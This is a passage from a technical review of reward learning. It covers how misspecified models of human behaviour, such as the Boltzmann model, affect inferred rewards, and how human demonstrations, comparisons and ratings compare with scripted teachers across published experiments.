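The theorem is accompanied by further bounds for specific biases, but these are too loose to be very reassuring. One covers people with mistaken beliefs about where their moves will take them. With five possible moves, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98 (each step of delay shrinks a reward by 2%), the limit on the divergence is 100,000 times the error in those beliefs. Hong and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. The error in the reward shrank as the model approached the demonstrator's behaviour, both for several simulated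 biases and for a policy fitted to the play of ten people.

### What the bound implies for environment design

Hong and colleagues did not study environment design, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their bound. Changing the maze changes both c and the divergence. A more informative maze improves the guarantee only if c grows by a larger factor than the divergence does.

Suppose 5% of people who prefer A miss the path in the original maze and moving the wall raises this to 40%, while the learner assumes 2% in both mazes. If the choice of goal is the only decision, the divergence for people who prefer A rises about 55-fold, from 0.016 to 0.90. To keep the bound the same, the redesign would also have to make c about 55 times as large. Doubling the length of a rug when the unknown is the penalty per square of rug would make the curvature only four times as large, provided the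 choice stayed equally balanced.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual error need not rise 55-fold. The bound also leaves out the error from having too few demonstrations, which an informative maze should reduce. But in a well-specified simulation the divergence is zero in every maze, so the test captures the benefit of more informative mazes without the added error from mazes that people find confusing.

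### Which errors does the Boltzmann model tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which departures from the assumed model still leave a method guaranteed to learn a good reward, given unlimited data. The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to them. The best plans under the learned reward are also the best under the true reward as long as the person makes every move at least occasionally and makes the best moves most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula.

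In the hidden-path example, this result depends on whether everyone sometimes misses the path or some people always miss it. If a person who prefers A notices the path on 60% of their trips, A is still their most common destination, and enough demonstrations will correct the learner. If 60% of people always notice it and 40% never do, those 40% go to B every time, and no number of demonstrations in that maze will correct the learner about their preference.

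Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong β does not change the learned ranking of plans, because it only multiplies the learned reward by a constant. This result again assumes unlimited data. With only a few demonstrations, setting β too high can do a lot of damage. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee under any misspecification.

The Boltzmann model is far less robust to errors about discounting and about how the environment works. The learner has to get both exactly right to be sure of finding a reward whose optimal plans are correct. This is a problem for environment design because a person who overlooks a path is planning for a different maze from the one the learner assumes. People seem especially likely to overlook paths when they see an altered maze for the first time.

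A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the learner is built with a discount factor of 0.9. Give each square an arbitrary number Φ, and add 0.9 × Φ(next square) − Φ(current square) to the reward for every move. Over a long route, the discounted additions cancel except for a fixed amount at the start. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 would act the same way with or without the additions, so that person's behavior cannot rule them out. But if the person's true factor is 0.91, each move leaves a remainder of −0.01 × Φ(next square). Where Φ is 1,000, entering the square appears to carry a penalty of 10, as much as the whole short route was worth in the rug example.

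In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all plans in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in the discount factor, or about how the environment works, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. In 2022, they had thought that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct plans.

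Hong and colleagues' negative result has also been extended to finite environments such as mazes. Under the Boltzmann model, no limit on the error in observed behaviour, however small, guarantees that the distance between the learned and true rewards is below the maximum of 1. For example, with β = 1, a person who values the short route 0.01 more than the detour takes the short route 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, but their rewards are as far apart as the scale allows.

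### How far does the pessimistic argument go?

These results suggest that success with Boltzmann demonstrators gives no reason to expect success with people, because every model of people is wrong and a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

However, Skalse and Abate's negative results are about guarantees, which fail if a single badly wrong reward fits the behaviour, however unlikely the learner is to choose it. In the discounting example, the badly wrong reward had a Φ of 1,000 on one square. A learner that considers only rewards with a few weights, such as one for rugs and one for distance, may not have such a reward among its candidates. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates could remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included.

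This largely explains why Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the demonstrations single out one reward, and in their gridworlds only one number was unknown. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. An experimenter who tells participants what to aim for can ensure that the true reward is among the candidates, but nobody can check this for what people want in ordinary life.

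The two teams also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate note that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank plans in opposite orders, which Hong and colleagues' squared distance would miss. But Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the size of rewards, so it counts a mistake about someone who barely cares which route they take as the worst possible error. Ignoring size is partly justified, because a person who hardly cares can behave identically to one who cares a lot but chooses very noisily. Still, the mistake would hardly matter to the first person and could matter a lot to the second.

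Simulations by Chan and colleagues show that biased behaviour can contain more information about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. They gave the learner the correct model of each bias and tested it on small random problems with 64 candidate rewards. Every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did, and strong optimism worked best.

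A driving simulation shows how this can happen. The learner had to infer which of four candidate rewards the driver had. It was scored by log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a score of 1.386. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner scored 0.690. The far-sighted driver always merged between two cars, while the short-sighted one overtook by going off the road if it cared enough about speed.

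Boltzmann noise can help a learner infer rewards. A perfectly rational person always takes a route worth 10, whether the alternative is worth 9 or 5. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how much they care. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems the Boltzmann demonstrator reveals the reward completely and the rational one reveals nothing. A simulated Boltzmann demonstrator may therefore be easier to learn from than a flawless one. But if real people's mistakes don't become rarer at the same rate as the stakes rise, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will misjudge how much people care.

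All these benefits depend on the learner modeling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly modeled a biased demonstrator as a Boltzmann one, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to figure in its planning. The learner inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

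The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid this, though. In many cases, it did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it modelled the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula. The same applies to the hidden-path example. A learner that assumed an oversight rate of 20% instead of 40% would calculate an 83% probability that a person who went to B preferred it. That is still too high, but much closer to the correct 71% than the original 98%. Someone would first have to watch people in the maze to know that the learner should allow for oversights.

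## What happens when people give the demonstrations?

Hong and colleagues studied real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a falling spacecraft gently on a pad. In their version, the pad's position varied and was the only part of the reward the learner didn't know. The learner had to infer it, as a number between 0 and 1, from how the player flew the craft.

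Ten people gave demonstration flights. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly in the two layouts where the pad was away from the middle. A learner that assumes skilled flying would tend to infer from those crashes that the pad was nearer the middle than it was.

Hong and colleagues pooled the ten people's flights and trained a single program to imitate them (behaviour cloning), then used this imitator in place of the human demonstrator. The learner assumed that each action came from the imitator with probability w, and otherwise from a near-optimal pilot. As w rose, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate. In a second version, the learner always assumed the near-optimal pilot, while the demonstrator changed step by step from that pilot into the imitator. The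 reward error again grew with the mismatch between the learner's model and the demonstrator.

These results fit the more encouraging of Hong and colleagues' two theorems, but the design guaranteed part of the outcome, because with a mixture like this the divergence between model and demonstrator has to fall as w rises. If the imitator fires a thruster 90% of the time in some situation and the near-optimal pilot 10%, the divergence is 1.76 at w = 0, 0.37 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 1. Only the fall in reward error was uncertain. At w = 1, the learner's model is exactly the program that stands in for the person, so the test is again a well-specified simulation. The values in between represent a researcher who already has the imitator and mixes it with the near-optimal pilot. Someone building a model of people from scratch could make other kinds of errors.

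The participants were also an unusual group. In their acknowledgements, Hong and colleagues thank members of their own laboratory and of Berkeley's wider AI research group for the demonstrations. No design algorithm chose the three layouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have more trouble with gravity in layouts picked to be informative.

### What did the players believe about the game?

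In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had earlier used the same game to try to work out what players were getting wrong. IRL normally takes the rules of the environment as known and infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead told players the goal and inferred what they believed about the game's physics.

Their model keeps the soft Boltzmann formula but calculates the Q-values in the game that the person imagines:

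Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability, as the person believes it, that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The program searches for the T that makes the observed actions most likely. An action that is disastrous in the real game can then be sensible given how the person thinks the game works.

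Twelve people took part, with an average age of 24. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help from a program, and Reddy and colleagues varied which came first. A slower version of the game, with weaker forces, best explained the unaided flights. This matches how people flew, as though gravity were weaker than it was. To help a player, the program worked out where their key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both).

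The players knew what to do. Without help, their average agreement with "I understood how to complete the task" was 6.42 out of 7, but their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" was only 2.75. With help, the second rating rose to 5.25.

It is less clear whether the players misunderstood gravity. They averaged 18 actions per minute unaided and 84 with help. Slow reactions could produce the same fit, because anyone with slow reactions would fly better in a slower game, whatever they believed about its physics. Reddy and colleagues compared their assistance only with no assistance, which can't separate the two explanations. The difference would matter in a new environment, where a wrong idea of gravity and slow reactions would cause different mistakes.

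Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users. In a 7 × 7 grid, they scrambled a simulated user's controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward from the user's moves. A learner that first worked out the scrambling, from tasks with known rewards, learned the reward accurately. They found that the user's beliefs were usually too difficult to learn without known rewards. Using this method outside the laboratory would require finding tasks where everyone already agrees on what the person wants.

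### The same mistake, over and over

A player who keeps misjudging gravity and a person who keeps overlooking the hidden path both violate the Boltzmann formula's assumption that mistakes are independent. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) measured how badly this assumption fits people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup.

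Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings that Carroll and colleagues (2020) had made of people playing with each other in three kitchens, for about three minutes a game. They don't report how many people played. The reward was known, and each model had to predict a player's next action from six possibilities. The score was cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the action the player took), so lower is better and guessing at random scores 1.79. The Boltzmann model did no better than random in any kitchen.

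Much of the Boltzmann model's poor score comes from people standing still. More than half of the recorded actions were "stay". Suppose that half of a player's actions are pauses, and that a model gives each pause a probability of 2% and each real move 80%. Its score is 2.07, worse than random, even though it predicts the real moves very well. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the pauses, the Boltzmann model improved but remained behind their own model and a program trained to imitate recorded players. The pauses had also made other models look better, including one that ignored the reward and seemed to rival the best model until the pauses were removed. The scores without pauses are therefore better evidence, and they show that the Boltzmann model is weaker than some alternatives but not useless.

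Laidlaw and Dragan's own model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to policies instead of to single routes or moves. A policy π is a complete rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation. Its probability is

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. The person is assumed to pick one policy and stick to it. Every action then gives information about which policy they picked, and so about what they will do next.

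The rug example shows the difference. Suppose the person walks to the exit once a day, β is 1, the rug is harmless, and the short route is worth 10 and the detour 9. A policy here is the probability p of taking the detour. Laidlaw and Dragan's model also needs a starting weight for each policy, before the reward is considered. Their usual setting favours people who nearly always do the same thing, and for two routes the weight is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(−0.8). Multiplying this weight by exp(β J) and applying Bayes' rule gives the middle columns below. In the last two columns, the learner again doesn't know whether the rug matters and starts at even odds. These are calculations for this example, not results from the study.

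| Detours so far, out of as many walks | Chance of a detour next, Boltzmann | Chance of a detour next, policy version | Probability that the rug matters, Boltzmann | Probability that the rug matters, policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% | 99% | 76% |

If the rug is known to be harmless, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will take the short route tomorrow, even after four detours in a row. If the rug might be harmful, the model treats the four detours as independent evidence and assigns a probability close to 1 that it is. The policy version allows for the possibility that the person detours out of habit, so the last three detours add little evidence.

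With real players, the policy version predicted actions nearly as well as the imitator, although it had no data from other players. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who returns to the same situation several times and makes the same poor move each time. Their model learns this pattern during the game, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a different move. They also trained programs to cooperate with each kind of modelled person. The programs trained with the policy version did better overall, but their partner in that test was a program that imitated people.

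Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward learning to future work, but they argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. This claim is too strong, because Skalse and Abate showed that a Boltzmann learner with enough data tolerates oddly distributed mistakes as long as the best move remains the most common. Pauses lower a prediction score but don't always mislead the learner about what someone wants, while a habit of making the second-best move does mislead it.

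### What can imitation learning add?

The most direct comparisons of human and machine demonstrations come from imitation learning, in which a program copies behaviour and researchers don't compare an inferred reward with a true one. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained six algorithms on recordings of robot arms. Some recordings came from a reinforcement-learning program at various stages of training, some from one experienced person steering the arm remotely, and some from six people of differing skill.

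Two of the algorithms show the pattern. BC-RNN copies the demonstrator's actions and keeps a memory of earlier steps. BCQ learns from the recordings which actions lead to success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Source of the demonstrations | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Program | 71 | 91 |
| Lift a cube | One expert | 100 | 100 |
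| Lift a cube | Six people | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can | Program | 69 | 75 |
| Move a can | One expert | 100 | 89 |
| Move a can | Six people | 100 | 63 |

A researcher with only the program's data would have chosen BCQ, but with human data it tied at best. The comparison is uneven, though, because the program's data included runs from early in its training, and BCQ, which is built to sort good actions from bad, had more to gain from that mix. Mandlekar and colleagues ran one test that bears on this objection. A single operator moved the can correctly from 100 starting positions and, from the same positions, threw it out of the bin. With this data BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and BC-RNN 70%, so a clear mixture of good and bad human demonstrations was not enough to restore BCQ's lead.

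The operators' skill made a large difference on a harder task, fitting a square nut over a rod. BC-RNN succeeded 66% of the time after 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 39% after 100 from the two worst. Adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best operators' raised BC-RNN's success rate from 66% to 73%, but lowered that of a simpler copying program without memory from 59% to 47%.

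Researchers still use the six operators' recordings. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which presents a new method for robot control, includes 900 of them in its tests. This keeps human data in the benchmark, but data from the same six people can't show whether the 2021 pattern holds for anyone else.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that the best version of adversarial imitation can depend on the source of the demonstrations. In this method, a second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. The researchers trained over 500,000 agents with different settings. For each of two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had 11 human and 11 machine demonstrations.

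The best reward with machine demonstrations was ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives to a piece of behaviour being the demonstrator's. With human demonstrations, it was −ln(1 − D). Under the first reward, the penalty for behaviour unlike the demonstrator's grows without limit. The reward is −4.6 when D is 1% and −9.2 when D is 0.01%, while the second reward is close to zero in both cases. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the milder version suits human data because the learner can't match people exactly, and they point out that people sometimes pause to think. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting situations usually helped with machine data and hurt with human data.

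The way the data were recorded may explain some of this. People could end a demonstration when they felt done, and some took longer than the 200 steps that every learner had to fill. They sometimes stopped before the door was fully open, where the reward is highest, and a few of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures. Orsini and colleagues accept that two tasks are too few for general conclusions, but also conclude that machine demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones.

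If the choice of demonstrator can reverse the ranking of two imitation methods, then in reward learning a design method's lead over random mazes could also shrink or disappear with people. The reasons may be similar, since the Boltzmann formula makes each move depend only on the current situation, while people pause and act on what happened earlier. The size of the losses doesn't carry over to reward learning, because a program that copies a crash will crash, whereas a reward learner with a good model of the pilot could infer the pilot's intended destination from the crash. The machine demonstrators were also trained agents rather than Boltzmann programs, and neither study scored a learned reward.

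### Slips, consistent errors and differences between people

Results can get worse with people for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. A person may slip at random, for example by pressing the wrong key despite knowing about the hidden path in the earlier maze. They may make a consistent error, such as overlooking that path on every trip. Or people may differ, with some always seeing the path and others never seeing it. More demonstrations average out random slips but not consistent errors, as the hidden-path example showed. Differences between people make results worse when the learner fits one model to everyone.

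Pooling people's demonstrations can make these causes look alike. Suppose six of ten people always pass an obstacle on the left and four always pass it on the right. A program that imitates all ten goes left 60% of the time, at random, and resembles none of them. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer a slight preference for the left, worth 0.41 in reward, and attribute the passes on the right to noise. In the same way, Hong and colleagues' imitator could have turned differences between their ten pilots into apparent slips. The gravity error remained after pooling because so many of the pilots made it.

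To tell the causes apart, researchers need to observe the same person in the same situation more than once, and then compare people. Laidlaw and Dragan's recordings allow the first step because players keep returning to the same spots in the kitchen. Reddy and colleagues did a version of the second step by fitting a separate model to each player's flights, and found that it matched the model from earlier players. But their program chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics, so it could have missed small differences between players.

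| Study | People | Random slips | Consistent errors | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 10, pooled | Can't separate them from differences between people | Yes, if most people share them | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | 12 | Assumed, not measured | Yes, but can't separate false beliefs from slow reactions | Only large ones |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Not reported | Tests whether slips alone explain the behaviour | Yes, when a player returns to the same situation | Adapts to each player but doesn't compare them |
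| Mandlekar and colleagues | 1 expert, and a group of 6 | No | No | Yes, between three skill levels with 2 people in each |
| Orsini and colleagues | Not reported | No | No | No |

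## How much is lost when people give the comparisons and ratings?

A person comparing two recorded clips only has to answer a question, so researchers can put the same kind of question to a scripted teacher, train the same learner on each set of answers, and measure how well each resulting robot behaves. Little else has to change, so the drop in score is a fairly direct estimate of the loss from using people. This loss is harder to isolate with demonstrations, because a person and a program steering the same robot differ in skill, planning and reaction time as well as in judgment.

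For the same reason, results for comparisons are weak evidence about demonstrations. Someone who would overlook the hidden path in the earlier maze will see it in a recording of someone walking down it. The Lunar Lander players who kept crashing could presumably still tell a crash from a landing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant for cases where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be very hard to demonstrate by steering the robot by hand.

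### The first paired tests

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then showed them pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the learner discarded the pair. The scripted teacher always picked the clip with the higher true reward, unlike a Boltzmann teacher, which sometimes picks the worse one.

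The learner used the Boltzmann formula with an added 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Suppose one clip is worth 5 more than the other and β is 1. Under the plain formula, a person picks the worse clip only 0.7% of the time, so one careless answer favours a reward that reverses the two values by 148 to 1. With the 10% allowance, the chance of picking the worse clip is 5.6%, and the same answer favours the reversed reward by only 17 to 1.

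Christiano and colleagues trained a learner on eight simulated robot tasks, using either 700 answers from human contractors or 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. For Ant, the researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. The true reward included a similar bonus that worked less well. The gain on Ant may therefore come more from the instructions than from the people, since a scripted teacher with the same preference might have done just as well.

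The same team also tried seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In most games, human comparisons worked as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 2,200 extra comparisons would take someone two to three hours. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked clearly better. A program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

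Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the usual shortfall in the games: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven pace at which contractors worked, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the game. The contractors' pace is separate from their judgment, so even this swap changed more than the answers. The clips also came from the program as it learned, so early answers affected which clips the teacher saw later.

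Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. One researcher also gave the answers for two of the robot tasks. A small difference between human and scripted results on any one task is therefore weak evidence.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison in nine games, with up to 6,800 answers per game. This time the learner had first studied human demonstrations and used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. Human answers led to better performance than scripted ones only in Beamrider. Performance was about the same in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards. Q*bert was no longer among the clear losses, so the damage from human answers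 seems to depend on the rest of the system.

Some of the damage came from contractors trying to help. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their answers favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This trapped the program in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which the researchers call a "reward pit". As an invented example, suppose the learned reward is 1 for each step towards a ladder and 0 for each step away. Walking 20 steps to the ladder gives a total reward of 20, but pacing back and forth for 1,000 steps gives 500. Pacing would add nothing only if each step away carried a penalty of 1, and people labelling two-second clips are unlikely to give answers that balance the rewards this way.

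Demonstrations have their own problems, as the same experiments show. In one version, the program automatically recorded a preference for the human players' clips over its own early clips. These extra labels helped in the three games that need the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the human players hadn't used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall. A person who had never thought of the trick might well prefer a clip that showed it.

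### Mistakes and different preferences

Ibarz and colleagues point out that when a learner with scripted answers scores badly, either the learned reward fits the answers poorly or the program fails to maximise that reward. Human answers add two possible causes, since people may mislabel clips or want something other than what the game's score measures.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the person labelling the clips penalised the character's death, while the game's score doesn't. The reward learned for this game was also very sensitive to labelling errors, which Ibarz and colleagues tested separately by adding mistakes to the scripted answers. A program that plays cautiously because its teacher dislikes deaths will score fewer points, so an experiment that uses the game's score will record a loss, even though the teacher might be satisfied with the program.

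Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the researchers told participants what to reward and wanted to recover that reward, the labels contain an error, perhaps because the instructions were unclear. If the aim is for the robot to do what the person wants, the game's score is the wrong measure. The gains on Ant and Enduro need the same caution, because people did better there by rewarding things that helped the program learn, not by reporting the true reward more accurately.

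Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the game's. In Q*bert, human answers didn't reflect the difference between covering one tile and covering two within a 25-step clip, but scripted answers did. Over 1,000 steps, both learned rewards matched the game's score well. People can therefore miss small differences without doing much harm, as long as their answers are broadly right.

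### A recent test with ten comparisons

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report paired scores in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* for a method that needs only ten labelled pairs of clips. A pretrained video network turns each clip into a list of numbers. The method matches unlabelled clips to the labelled ones they resemble and carries the preferences over, which yields labels for thousands more pairs. It learns a reward from all the labelled pairs, then a policy from a fixed set of recordings. Because the recordings are fixed, early answers cannot change the later clips, unlike in the Atari experiments.

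The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from a dataset that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected for *Preference Transformer*. Four people without a robotics background labelled the clips of a robot arm. The first three rows below show normalised scores and the next four show success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. The "no reward" column is from a separate test in which Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero and trained the policy with the same algorithm.

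| Dataset | No reward | Scripted teacher | Human teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 | +3.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 | −6.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 | −17.3 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 | +1.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 | −0.8 |
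| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 | −1.7 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 | −3.2 (before rounding) |

Luu and colleagues write that they used six datasets, but their table of paired results has seven rows, and the averages are correct for all seven. The table also has identical scripted entries for the plate and the puck. The main results list the same two averages but a spread of 7.4 for the puck, so the puck's spread in the paired table is probably a copying error and its average probably isn't. The human spreads in these two rows are also identical, so the ± 11.3 for the puck may be another error.

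The average loss was about three points, but it came entirely from the two Walker2d datasets, which lost 24.2 points between them. The other five gained 1.9 in total. Luu and colleagues describe the drop on Walker2d as slight, but on the medium-expert recordings it is about five times its standard error. No other difference reaches twice its standard error.

With human labels, this Walker2d robot also scored about ten points lower than a robot trained with no reward. A robot can do well here without a reward because the training algorithm stays close to the recorded behaviour, and half of these recordings come from an expert. Plain copying scored 100.4. The human labels therefore seem to have led the robot away from good behaviour it would otherwise have imitated. Luu and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that the true reward includes the energy the robot uses, which a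 viewer can't see in a video. Another is that one or two wrong answers out of ten spread to thousands of other pairs.

The average loss is also larger when measured against the "no reward" column, which gives the score a robot gets without any information about the reward. Scripted labels raised that score by 24.5 points and human labels by 21.3, so human labels brought 13% less improvement, although the average score was only 4% lower.

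The paired table omits the medium-replay recordings of Hopper, where human labels would probably have done better than scripted ones. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels, even in large numbers, were ineffective there for the methods they compared. They therefore used human labels in their main results and reached a score of 91.1, compared with 87.5 for training on the true reward.

Ten answers are very few for measuring how people differ from a program. A person who gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly and so giving the same labels as the scripted teacher. The standard deviations measure variation across repeated training runs, not across groups of people. Researchers could run a larger test with existing resources. The preference data from Kim, Park and colleagues contain up to 500 comparisons per dataset, and *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan,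 Hao and colleagues, 2024) offers a platform and benchmark for several kinds of human feedback.

### Ratings from eight people

The user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested R4, a method that learns from ratings. At each step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted reward, and adjusts the reward until this ranking agrees with the ratings. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that moves its tip to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper. The researchers used 100 ratings per person for each task and trained five rewards per person, each with its own robot.

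On Reacher, robots trained on human ratings did worse than robots trained on simulated ones. The researchers call the gap small and attribute it to human noise. The final scores in their separate tables were −27.7 with human ratings and −19.9 with simulated ratings, where closer to zero is better. These scores may not be directly comparable, because the simulated data had equally many clips in each of four classes, while participants chose their own scales, used between 4 and 12 classes, and sometimes put only one clip in a class. Both scores are worse than −13.3, the average for the clips that participants rated.

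R4 kept most of its lead over an older rating method when people gave the ratings instead of a program. Its lead on Reacher was 19.2 points with simulated ratings and 17.0 with human ones, and it also won on Hopper with human ratings. A researcher using the simulated ratings to choose between these two methods would have picked the right one.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The simulated teacher could do this only near a cut-off, because it sorted clips into classes by their reward. The researchers take this as a sign that people have preferences the true reward leaves out. It could equally be inconsistency, since a person whose standards drift during an hour of rating would produce the same pattern. The distinction matters for R4 because it fits the average rating. As with demonstrations, more data would average out inconsistency but not a consistent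 preference, such as one for smooth movement.

### Why the loss may be larger elsewhere

The table brings the paired tests together. Scores for the study by Luu and colleagues are averages over the datasets in each group.

| Study | People | Human answers | Runs with human answers | Human compared with scripted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 8 robot tasks | Contractors, number not reported; an author on 2 tasks | 700 comparisons per task | 1 per task | Half as efficient to equally efficient; better on Ant |
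| Christiano and colleagues, 7 Atari games | Contractors, number not reported | 5,500 comparisons per game | 1 per game | Similar or slightly worse on most; failed on Q*bert; better on Enduro |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 9 Atari games | Contractors, number not reported | 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons per game | 1 in the comparison of learned rewards | Similar on most; clearly worse on 3; better on 1 |
| Luu and colleagues, 3 walking and hopping datasets | Labels from an earlier dataset | 10 comparisons per dataset | 5 per dataset | 86.5 against 93.4 |
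| Luu and colleagues, 4 robot-arm datasets | 4 | 10 comparisons per dataset | 5 per dataset | 67.2 against 67.6 |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Reacher | 7 | 100 ratings per person | 5 per person | Slightly worse |

Most of these tasks are easy to judge by eye. People can see whether a drawer opens or a hopping robot falls over. In the R4 study, seven of the eight participants gave some branch of computing as their expertise. The instructions also helped participants considerably by describing what good and bad behaviour looked like, down to the order in which to rank typical Reacher clips, and encouraging them to skip any clip they felt unsure about. Skipping unclear clips is sensible when collecting data, but it removes the cases where a person and a program are most likely to disagree.

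The losses in the Atari games are consistent with this concern. Two of the worst results came from Q*bert, where short clips are confusing, and Montezuma's Revenge, where most of what matters happens outside any one clip. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand very short clips, and that longer clips were often easier to compare in the Atari games because they gave more context. Longer clips also take longer to watch, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which people spent most of their effort watching the clip rather than working out the situation. If an action's consequences appear only minutes later, a person watching a two-second clip won't see them, and a scripted teacher that adds up the reward within the clip won't count them. The person and the scripted teacher could then agree closely while both gave the learner poor advice.

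## Do designed environments and chosen queries still help when people respond?

Simulated answers can make a method look more accurate than it will be with people, and they can put two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a learner that chooses its questions scores 0.95 in simulation, and a baseline that asks random questions scores 0.80. If they score 0.75 and 0.60 with people, both have lost 0.20, but the order is the same as in simulation. If they score 0.75 and 0.78, the order is reversed. The first learner's score drops by the same amount in both cases, so researchers also have to test the baseline with people to check the order.

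Most of the paired tests of human and scripted answers measured the drop in accuracy. For environment design and active query selection, the ranking of the methods matters more, because the usual alternative is a random draw, which takes almost no computation.

### How CRED designs a question

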